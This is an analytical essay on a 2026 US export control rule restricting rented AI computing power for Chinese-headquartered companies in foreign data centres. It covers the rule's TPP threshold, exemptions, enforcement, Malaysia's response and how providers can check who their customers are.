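The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as covering chips "destined for use in data centers" that will provide the computing power, and does not say that the covered company must use those particular chips. Suppose the Osaka data centre has 10,000 chips, rents 1,000 of them to the Shanghai developer, and orders 500 more for a Japanese hospital group. Read literally, the rule requires a licence for the hospital group's chips too.

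One large Chinese customer could therefore slow a data centre's purchases for all its other customers. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves companies from D:5 countries and Macau from the rest, though some operators may find it simpler to drop the Chinese customer.

### Computing power "to or for" a company

Computing power counts as "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the conversion BIS used in the AI Diffusion Rule. The threshold applies to the covered companies' access, so the data centre itself can be much larger.

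The rule applies in much the same way whatever the computing power is used for. BIS says it wants to control computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. A Chinese company that uses 1,000 H100s in Osaka to answer questions from Japanese users is therefore in the same position as one that uses them to train a new model, and so is a Chinese bank that uses them to detect fraud.

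The new restrictions apply only if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a Country Group D:5 country, but the data centre can be elsewhere, such as in Osaka. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the group contains more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and Libya, but incorrectly described the restrictions as applying to data centres in those countries.

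The words "to or for" and "direct or indirect access" make it harder to hide the real customer. If a Singapore reseller rents the cluster and passes it on to the Shanghai developer, the developer has indirect access. If the data centre's engineers run the training job and send the developer the finished model, they have provided the computing power "for" the developer, even though the developer never logged in.

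The wording is less clear about finished applications. If a Chinese company builds a popular product on an American model and sends it millions of questions a day, the American developer chooses the hardware and runs the model, but the Chinese company is in some sense using the chips. BIS's emphasis on access to computing power suggests that it had rented clusters in mind, and only a very heavy user would need the full capacity of 760 H100s. But "indirect" is a broad word, and an AI developer with such a customer would be wise to ask BIS whether the rule applies.

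### When a data centre's customers change

The control still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing significant computing power to the covered companies, BIS requires a licence from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale, so a second-hand buyer is also covered.

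Suppose the Shanghai developer rents 700 H100s in Osaka, a number below the threshold, and asks in June for 200 more. The chips don't move, but their use changes, and BIS treats a change in use as an in-country transfer. The licence must be in place before the developer gets the extra 200.

It may be hard to tell who has to apply when several companies share these roles. The company that assigns machines to customers seems to best fit "party making the transfer", because it decides who uses them. But BIS names the owner first, so a leasing firm that has never dealt with the customer may want its contract to require notice before anyone crosses the threshold.

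A customer can also become a covered company through a change of ownership. If a Chinese group buys a Korean software company that rents 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Osaka, the software company's ultimate parent is now in China. On a literal reading of the rule, the data centre needs a licence to keep renting the chips to it.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies", saying they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems choose which products or videos to show each user. The exemption presumably matters most to Chinese-owned shopping and video apps with many users abroad, which need computing power close to those users.

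The exemption depends on what the software does, and a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. If the customer switches to training, the exempt use ends and the rule on changes of use applies. But a provider that can't see a customer's programs may have only the customer's assurance that the use hasn't changed.

The two kinds of work are also harder to separate than they once were. A company may use a large language model to write product descriptions or work out what a shopper wants, then feed the results into its recommendations. A provider would need to know whether the whole system qualifies or only the ranking part.

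### Case-by-case review

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. Its policy is stricter for companies that want to own the chips. In January 2026, BIS kept a presumption of denial for exports to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, even for sites elsewhere. BIS would therefore refuse the chips by default if the Shanghai developer built its own data centre in Osaka, but it is supposed to consider the facts of the case if the developer rents from the Japanese operator instead.

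The difference makes sense because the Japanese operator can disconnect the developer, and BIS can set licence conditions that the operator has to follow.

However, BIS has said that the older headquarters requirement covers chips supplied "for" the companies concerned. If that includes chips that a provider buys to serve a Chinese customer, the Osaka order falls under both requirements, and BIS reviews an application under every policy that applies. The presumption of denial could then override the case-by-case review. The new policy has a clear purpose only if the older requirement is narrower than BIS suggests, or if BIS gives the new policy priority for rented computing.

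### Ninety days for existing suppliers

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence they must have to continue. An operator that applies in late January could miss the deadline if BIS takes too long to decide. Morrison Foerster describes a separate, conditional allowance of 30 days for chips that were in transit when the rule took effect.

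An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could mean that BIS adds it to the Entity List or refuses licences for exports to it. This is an unusual penalty, because BIS normally fines those who breach a licence requirement or refers the case to prosecutors. BIS may have chosen it because most of these operators are foreign companies that want more American chips. It may also have doubted that it could punish an operator merely for continuing a service that BIS had long treated as outside the EAR.

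The threat is strongest against a data centre that plans to grow. An operator that already has all the chips it wants and a three-year contract with a Chinese customer may decide that the contract is worth more than next year's chips. It would still need spare parts and, eventually, replacements.

Ninety days is also long enough for some large training runs. A customer with a cluster as large as the one in Heim and Egan's 60-day estimate could start a run when the rule took effect and finish it a month before the deadline.

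The 90-day deadline does not seem to apply to a data centre whose only large Chinese customer is running a recommender system. BIS states the exemption immediately after the deadline and introduces it with "However", which suggests that the exemption applies to the deadline too.

### Licences for five more countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

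According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS says this exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence as long as it serves American and Malaysian customers, but its supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 if the company rents a large cluster to the Shanghai developer.

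This part of the rule could restrict listed companies as much as section 744.24 does. A locally owned data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence for its chips, so BIS can make it promise to turn away companies on the Entity List, as it already does for data centres in China that receive H200s. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia would not have to make that promise.

The rule also restores the licence requirements that applied to other country groups before the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries and chip packagers have to assume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. Without this change, a company that could no longer rent American chips might have found it easier to have its own made abroad.

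### How the rule came about

It was unusual for BIS to credit a rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

The Treasury and Commerce Departments had been arguing in public over Megaspeed, which BIS put on the Entity List a week after releasing the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

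The Commerce and Justice Departments replied in a joint statement that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

Who drafted the rule could matter. A company that does not understand a phrase in the EAR normally asks BIS, which will have to explain a text that other parts of the government wrote. If the departments disagree about how strict the rule should be, they may also disagree about what "indirect access" means and which licences to grant.

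The timing is also surprising, because BIS released the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for a trip to Asia on which he expected to meet President Xi. Eleven days earlier, it had extended the suspension of its ownership rule, which news reports linked to the trade truce with China. The administration was thus willing to restrict rented computing power for almost every large Chinese company while keeping a rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies suspended.

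The rule runs to 132 pages, as Johnson reported, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the main subjects of comment to include the threshold and how it adds up computing power across sites. The comment period ends only four weeks before existing suppliers need their licences, so BIS would have to act quickly for any changes to help them.

### First reactions in Malaysia

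Much of the early public reaction came from Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government had asked Washington to clarify the restrictions and would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements.

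By 1 December Johari was telling parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of who was buying the chips. Malaysia has asked the United States for the names of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, because American suppliers know who their direct customers are, and exporters to Malaysia must now either apply to BIS for a licence or send it regular reports. But even a complete list of importers would not show who uses the chips remotely.

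The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a firmer position the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he would accept a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

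Anwar's answer is about where factories may send their chips. Even if Malaysia got everything he asked for, its data centres would still need licences to serve large Chinese customers, because section 744.24 restricts who may use chips in data centres. The rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so it doesn't legally depend on Malaysia's consent. But BIS has few officials in the country and will need local help to enforce it.

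BIS has given Malaysia a reason to monitor who uses the chips. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements or lowering their status in the export control system. A government that cannot see who uses the chips may have trouble showing that it does not tolerate evasion.

### Four customers under two designs

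Egan and Heim proposed requiring a licence for the service when the customer is on the Entity List. Section 744.24 instead requires a licence for the chips and selects customers by where they are headquartered.

The table compares the results for four customers. The results for the Entity List design assume the sample clause from the previous section, backed by a new law so that it covers all providers, and a threshold as high as the one in section 744.24. None of the customers is running a recommender system, and the data centres are in Osaka unless the table lists another location.

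| Customer | Limit tied to the Entity List | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed Chinese company renting 500 H100s | No licence | No licence, unless other companies' use counts too |
| Unlisted Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s | No licence | Licence needed for the chips |
| Listed Singapore company with no Chinese parent, renting 5,000 H100s | Licence needed for the service | No licence, unless the computing is for a covered company |
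| Listed Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia | Licence needed for the service | Probably no licence |

The first customer is below the threshold under both designs, but it is unclear whether other tenants' computing power counts towards the same total. If a second Chinese company also rents 500 H100s in Osaka, the two together exceed 12,000,000 TPP. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster's summary measures the access at the data centre, which suggests adding the two together. On that reading, a provider could need a licence to serve a company that is well within the limit, because a competitor also rents computing power in the same data centre.

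The designs also differ if the first customer rents from several providers. The sample clause counts all the computing power that a provider knows the company is renting, from any source, whereas Section 744.24 counts only what one data centre or a group of linked ones provides. A company that rents 500 H100s from each of four unconnected operators would exceed the sample clause's limit once the operators knew about each other, but might never exceed the limit in Section 744.24.

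Egan and Heim's rule and Section 744.24 differ most in practice in how they treat a developer such as DeepSeek, which is apparently still unlisted. Under Egan and Heim's rule, a provider could have rented computing power to the developer and would have been asked to report anything suspicious. Section 744.24 requires a licence for the rental, which BIS can still grant.

The results are reversed for the third customer. If Megaspeed, for example, has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, its own computing does not count towards the threshold. If it rents the chips to supply a Chinese developer, the developer has indirect access and the developer's use counts. So the Osaka data centre would have to find out what a listed company was doing with the chips before it knew whether section 744.24 applied.

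The data centre could also need the ordinary licence required by the listed company's entry. That depends on an older question, whether a listed company that only logs in is an "end user". Section 744.24 slightly strengthens the argument that it is not. If remote use already made a listed company a party to the sale of the chips, its provider would need a licence for even a single chip, and BIS would have had less need for a special rule with a threshold. But BIS calls the rule an extension of existing controls and could reply that the threshold applies only to companies that are not listed.

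The fourth customer shows the limits of controlling chip exports, because the chips in Virginia are not exported. BIS says in its introduction that section 744.24 covers data centres "wherever located", which most likely means in any foreign country, including those where ordinary chip sales need no licence, but not in the United States. The same introduction refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, and the BIS press release refers to data centres "in third countries".

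The phrase could still matter to an operator that runs sites in Virginia and Osaka as one linked system, because the Chinese customer's use of the Virginia site might count towards the threshold. The operator's supplier might then need a licence to send more chips to Osaka. Keeping the two sites separate avoids the problem.

Section 744.24 therefore doesn't prevent a listed Chinese company that can't rent 5,000 H100s in Osaka from renting them in Virginia. Only the controls on US persons might stop it there.

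### The Entity List as a threat

In the rule, BIS lists "Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions" among the possible consequences for foreign people and companies involved in evasion. The likely targets are resellers, shell companies and data-centre operators that help a Chinese developer get around the licence requirement.

Adding a data-centre operator in Johor to the Entity List could be more effective than adding another AI developer in Beijing, which already has trouble getting advanced chips. The operator depends on American servers, software and spare parts, and a broad listing would require a licence for all of them. The operator might also lose customers who do not want to rely on a provider that can't repair its machines.

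BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List four days after the rule took effect. It did not rely on section 744.24, but other operators in the region will have seen that they could be listed too. BIS cannot list American cloud companies, so it has to rely on the ordinary penalties for breaking the EAR to deter them.

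## How much computing power is too much: setting and measuring the threshold

A limit on rented computing power can apply to capacity or to cumulative use. Capacity is how fast the chips available to a customer can compute. Cumulative use is the number of operations they perform over a period, such as a training run or a year. Section 744.24 limits capacity to 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), whereas Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have limited cumulative use.

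Whether the limit applies to computing power at any one time or to total computing over the rental affects who needs permission. Suppose one company rents 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week and another rents 700 for a year. Only the first exceeds the limit in section 744.24, but the second can do about 24 times as much computing in total.

### How to calculate TPP

The formula is in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List:

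TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These steps make up most of the work in training or running an AI model. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference. If a chip still scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts.

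Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Both give the same result:

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830

Nvidia's data sheets also list speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The EAR use the ordinary, "dense" speeds, so a provider that used the sparse speeds by mistake would think it could rent out only half as many chips as the rule allows.

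Nvidia's figures for the GB200 version of its newer Blackwell chip work out at 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,000 × 8 = 40,000.

BIS also uses TPP to limit how powerful a single chip may be. Under the January 2026 policy on chips for China, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100, while the GB200 is far above the limit.

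### From 12,000,000 TPP to chips and racks

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that a data centre can provide to the covered companies without a licence under section 744.24.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Approximate space |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 758 | 24 racks, with four eight-chip servers in each |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 300 | Just over four 72-chip racks |
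| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 60,000 | 200 | Just under three 72-chip racks |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | Just over one 72-chip rack |

Four full GB200 racks come to 11,520,000 TPP, so a customer can rent four but not five. The Rubin figure uses Nvidia's stated speed for training. Nvidia gives a higher speed for running models, and if BIS counted the higher speed, a single Rubin rack would be over the limit.

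A contract for a fixed number of chips can cross the threshold when the provider upgrades its machines. A customer with 500 H100s uses about 7.9 million TPP, which rises to 20 million if the provider moves the customer to 500 GB200s. Contracts with covered companies should therefore state a maximum TPP as well as a number of chips.

### What a customer could train

To find out what this capacity can do, TPP has to be turned back into operations. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40 percent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. In 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, the customer would get

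7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the speed and cut the time to a little over five years.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. With 758 H100s working at 16 bits, training GPT-4 would take about two years and training Grok 4 more than fifty. The leading developers don't publish these totals for their current models, which probably took more operations to train.

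A developer therefore can't train a frontier model within the threshold, but it can still train a useful one. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, according to its technical report. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. With 758 H100s, the same work would take about five months. A developer could also adapt an existing model or test ideas for a larger run at home.

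If BIS wanted only to prevent frontier training, it could have set the threshold much higher. A cluster with ten times the threshold capacity would still take about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision, or six months at 8-bit. Heim and Egan estimate that a 60-day run would need 48,000 H100s, which is more than 60 times the threshold. The low threshold does leave a margin for error, because a developer would need more than 60 separate data centres, each under the limit, to match that cluster.

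### What a customer could run

The threshold has more effect on companies that run models for many users. DeepSeek reported that its public service used an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day in February 2025 and generated 168 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At that rate, 758 H800s could have generated about 70 billion tokens a day. This is plenty for a company's own staff or a medium-sized product, but DeepSeek would have needed a licence to run its whole service on rented chips in one foreign data centre.

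The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to control both training and running advanced models. The threshold fits running them better than training them, at least if "advanced" means frontier models.

But TPP is a poor measure of how fast a chip can run a model, because it leaves out memory. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than multiplying them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but considerably faster memory, so 758 H200s use the same share of the allowance as 758 H100s but can serve more users. PolicyRisk reports that BIS's January policy also requires a chip's total memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A drafter could add a similar ceiling on the combined bandwidth of all a customer's chips. Providers would then have to track two totals, and a customer doing something harmless that needs fast memory,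 such as weather forecasting, might need a licence because it exceeded the bandwidth ceiling.

### Limiting total operations

A cumulative limit uses the same quantities as the training estimate:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × active time

Egan and Heim chose to measure computing power in operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at a customer's programs. They proposed an initial threshold at about the level of GPT-4 but gave no number of operations. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, and thought that anyone affected could afford the paperwork.

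An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Heim and Egan's example of 48,000 chips running for 60 days comes to 69 million chip-hours.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours, but often not the utilisation or the bit length. If the rule let customers report these themselves, some would report low figures. A limit in TPP-hours, the TPP of the customer's chips multiplied by the hours it rents them, would be simpler. On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ operations correspond to about 1.1 trillion TPP-hours. The provider could calculate the total from its invoices. This would be somewhat unfair to customers whose chips sit idle or whose programs run badly, since they would use up their allowance without getting the computing.

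Egan and Heim note that failed runs and refinements can bring a developer's total computing use to two to four times the amount in the final training run. A limit of 10²⁶ on everything the customer rents would therefore affect developers whose final runs use as little as a quarter of that.

With a cumulative limit, the provider may also not know at the start whether the customer will cross it. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the limit. They expected few customers to come near it, because most would use either far less than a frontier developer or clearly more. That was plausible for a threshold equivalent to tens of millions of dollars, but it is less so for the one in section 744.24. At two dollars per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, an amount a large bank or car maker might well spend.

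A capacity limit is easier to apply than a limit on total computation, and it suits running models, which continues for as long as the service is offered. But a customer who stays within a capacity limit can still accumulate a lot of computation over time. Three years at the threshold is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. The best rule would probably require a licence when a customer exceeds either a capacity limit or a twelve-month total.

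### Splitting use among providers

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers split their deposits to avoid being reported, which is now a crime called structuring. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to split their use of computing power in the same way to stay under a threshold.

They thought practical difficulties would limit this. Chips were scarce, so a customer who wanted thousands had to negotiate with a sales team, and developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster. That preference applies to most training but not to running models. A company can stay under the limit in section 744.24 by putting a copy of its model in each of ten unconnected data centres, because the copies don't need to communicate.

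The drafter can count everything the customer rents from all providers, as the sample clause does. But each provider knows only its own share. The drafter could require the customer to declare its other contracts, which is simple but works only if the customer is honest. Providers could compare customer lists, but they are competitors, and American antitrust law may restrict what they tell each other. Egan and Heim recommended official guidance on this point. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

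A simpler solution would be for every provider to report its large customers to BIS, which would add up the totals. The reporting level would have to be well below the threshold, perhaps a tenth of it, so BIS would receive information about many customers who are doing nothing wrong. BIS would also need a way to check the reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits of the capacity assigned to customers, which could serve this purpose. The reports would still leave out foreign providers that had no reason to cooperate.

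### Linked data centres

Section 744.24 deals with part of this problem by adding up access across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, the term covers sites whose connections let them pool machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate "as a unified whole". Without such a provision, an operator could split a large cluster between two buildings and treat each as a separate data centre.

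In some cases it is easy to tell whether separate data centres should count together. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart by optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. If an operator built such a system outside the United States, both sites would surely count together.

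Ordinary cloud services are harder to classify. A large cloud company copies data between its sites so that customers can keep working if one fails, and it may send new jobs to whichever site has room. This resembles what the definition describes, even if the connections are much too slow for a normal training run to use more than one site at once. On a broad reading of the definition, most of the company's foreign data centres would form a single unit, and three hundred H100s rented to a covered company in each of three cities would require a licence.

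BIS could narrow the definition to sites that can work on the same training job, for example by setting a minimum speed for the connection between them. That would spare ordinary cloud services, but the minimum speed would soon be out of date. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo. Using it, eight groups of chips trained small language models about as well as usual while communicating 500 times less. As such methods improve, a slow connection becomes weaker evidence that sites can't train a model together. A narrow definition would also let a company spread the work of running models over as many sites as it liked.

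A better rule would count all the computing power a customer rents from one operator and its affiliates, whether or not the sites are linked. The operator already has the figures in its billing system and would have no reason to cut useful connections between sites to stay under the limit. A multinational company with small, unrelated projects in ten countries might need a licence, but that seems acceptable if BIS approves such cases quickly. A customer that links two operators' sites over the internet would still escape the limit unless the operators or BIS compared records.

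### Capacity that many customers share

In a shared cloud, customers often draw on a common pool of chips instead of renting particular ones. A customer might use 300 H100s on average and 900 during its busiest hour, while its account allows up to 2,000. Only the average is below the threshold. The drafter has to specify which figure counts, or providers will choose the one that suits them.

A capacity limit is safest when it is based on the maximum the account allows, since that is how much the customer could use at any time without asking. The provider can enforce it automatically by setting a quota just below the threshold. Customers with uneven demand would lose some of the flexibility they chose a cloud service for. Using a monthly average would help them, but a developer could then rent a very large cluster for a few days and nothing for the rest of the month.

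A shared data centre also raises the question of whether to add together the computing power used by different customers. If the threshold covers all the companies from D:5 countries and Macau together, twenty small firms with 40 H100s each would exceed it, although none of them could train anything remarkable. Counting each corporate group separately fits the purpose of the rule better. But it would encourage customers to divide one project among companies that look unrelated, so the rule should combine the use of customers who act together. The provider would then have to investigate who is behind them, which is more work than adding up TPP figures. BIS could settle how to count customers' use when it replies to comments on the rule.

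### When the threshold goes out of date

A limit on the number of chips would become looser with every new generation. TPP avoids this because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance, but it is an imperfect measure. Blackwell Ultra has a TPP of 60,000, against 40,000 for the earlier GB200, because Nvidia made it faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but it is no faster at 8-bit arithmetic. A customer that trains with 8-bit numbers can therefore rent only 200 of the newer chips instead of 300, and gets a third less computing power from the same allowance.

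BIS could measure all chips at a fixed bit length, such as 8. That would be fairer to this customer but would undercount the capacity of a customer that uses 4-bit numbers, which are increasingly common for running models. It would also require a second score for each chip. The present formula errs on the strict side, but correcting this is probably not worth complicating the rule.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, developers in November 2028 would need 12,000,000 TPP to do what would have taken 96,000,000 in November 2026.

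The largest developers keep using more computing power, so a fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of what the leaders have. Whether BIS should raise or lower it depends on the aim. The threshold can rise as the frontier moves if BIS wants to keep Chinese developers well behind American ones, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from building a model with a particular dangerous ability. Egan and Heim add that society may learn to cope with a danger, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

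They recommended regular reviews by government and industry. In its 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it encourages its own experts and its technical advisory committees to reassess controls regularly, but this encouragement doesn't set a deadline. A rule could require a yearly review and state what BIS must consider, including the computing power needed to match a chosen set of existing models.

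An automatic formula, such as halving the threshold every eight months, would be more predictable but would depend on an uncertain estimate. After two years the threshold would be 1,500,000 TPP, about 95 H100s, and many ordinary businesses would need licences. A review avoids that but makes long contracts riskier. A provider that has promised a customer 250 GB200s for three years is below the threshold today but would need a licence if BIS reduced it to 8,000,000 TPP. BIS could let existing contracts finish, but customers who expected a reduction would then sign the longest contracts they could.

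## What a provider must find out about its customers

A provider's billing system shows how many chips each customer is renting. It is much harder to find out who owns the customer, or whether the customer is passing the chips on to someone else. The EAR contain no general duty to investigate either. Many of a provider's obligations depend on what it knows, but BIS can treat a provider as knowing something it deliberately avoided asking about.

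### Knowledge and warning signs

Under section 772.1 of the EAR, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of the fact, or aware of a high probability that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness if the company ignored information it had or deliberately avoided getting it, which lawyers call wilful blindness. If a provider's sales manager tells staff to leave the "parent company" box empty on forms from Chinese-speaking customers, the provider could not use the empty boxes to argue that it didn't know who owned those customers.

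A high probability is more than a suspicion. Many Singapore software companies have Chinese investors, but that doesn't make it highly probable that a particular one has a Chinese parent.

BIS's customer guidance, in Supplement No. 3 to part 732, explains when an exporter has to ask questions. If nothing looks wrong, the exporter can normally rely on what the customer says. If there is a warning sign, called a "red flag", the exporter has to look into it and decide whether the explanation is believable. If it isn't, the exporter should hold off or apply to BIS. Typical red flags are a customer who won't say what a product is for and an order that doesn't fit the customer's business. BIS added eight more in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Guidance from May 2025 also treats it as a red flag when a data centre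 buyer can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers it is ordering.

BIS wrote this guidance mainly for people who sell goods. A seller may deal with a customer for a few weeks, but a provider may serve one for three years, receiving payments, support requests and logins throughout. Any of these can contain a warning sign, so a provider that checks a customer only at signing will probably miss some.

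### Where ignorance is a defence

Civil liability under the EAR is generally strict, so an honest mistake is no defence. But some licence requirements apply only if the supplier has knowledge of a particular fact, so a supplier without that knowledge doesn't need a licence. The rules on computing power include both requirements that depend on knowledge and requirements that don't.

| Question | Does the supplier's knowledge matter? | Example of a mistake |
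|---|---|---|
| Is the chip controlled? | No | The seller misreads the data sheet |
| Is it going to a country that needs a licence? | No | The seller thinks Malaysia is still exempt |
| Is a party to the sale on the Entity List? | No, as BIS applies the list | The seller's screening software misses an alias |
| Will the data centre provide computing power above the threshold to a covered company? | Yes | The customer hides its Chinese parent |
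| Has a data centre begun to do so with chips it already has? | Probably | A reseller brings in a Chinese customer without telling the operator |

The last answer is uncertain because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster describes a single requirement that applies to exporters, reexporters and transferors who have knowledge at the time of the transaction. That should include an operator whose chips change use. But in its introduction to the rule, BIS says that such an operator must get a licence and does not mention knowledge. Strict liability would be harsh, since the operator may have no way of discovering a well-hidden customer. BIS should confirm in the final rule that the knowledge condition applies to these operators too.

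The knowledge requirement probably concerns facts, not their legal effect. On that reading, an operator that knows it is renting 800 H100s to a Shanghai developer has the required knowledge, even if it wrongly calculates that they total less than 12,000,000 TPP. The error might reduce the penalty but would be a poor defence.

The drafter of a limit tied to the Entity List could reasonably apply strict liability to the name check and require knowledge for everything else. Any provider can check a customer's name against the list, but few can be sure of discovering a hidden owner or the customer's second contract with a competing provider.

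### The checks that Egan and Heim proposed

The know-your-customer (KYC) scheme that Egan and Heim proposed would require providers to investigate their customers instead of only reacting to what they happen to learn. It copies the rules for banks, which have to identify their customers and those customers' owners, look more closely at risky customers, and report suspicious activity.

The full checks would apply only to customers at or above the computing threshold. The provider would begin them before a customer reached the threshold, and would cut off the customer's access if it had not finished by then.

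The provider would first establish that the customer is a real company by collecting proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number, the articles of association, and the names of the directors and senior managers. Then it would identify the key personnel and the "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. For each person, the provider would record the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number, and check the information against government registers.

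This definition doesn't quite fit export controls, because beneficial owners are people, while the Entity List and the headquarters test mostly concern companies. A firm owned by a Chinese state enterprise may have no individual owner. The 25 percent cut-off can also miss shareholders that are on the Entity List. If three listed firms each hold 20 percent of a customer, none reaches the cut-off, but their combined 60 percent would be enough to restrict the customer under BIS's suspended ownership rule. A provider checking for export purposes would need to know the whole chain of companies above the customer, including those with stakes well below 25 percent.

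Egan and Heim hoped that a new Treasury register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it easier to find out who owns shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, so the register is now little help in checking American customers. It was never likely to help much with customers in Singapore.

The customer would also explain in general terms what it wanted the computing for and whether it would sublet any. The provider would check the names against the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list, and then look for less obvious signs of risk. Egan and Heim suggest several:

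- a director or senior manager who currently works with a research institution in a country of concern
- logins from such a country, or large amounts of data going there
- money from an unclear source, which the customer might have to explain or lose access
- a request for far more computing than developers normally need for a leading model

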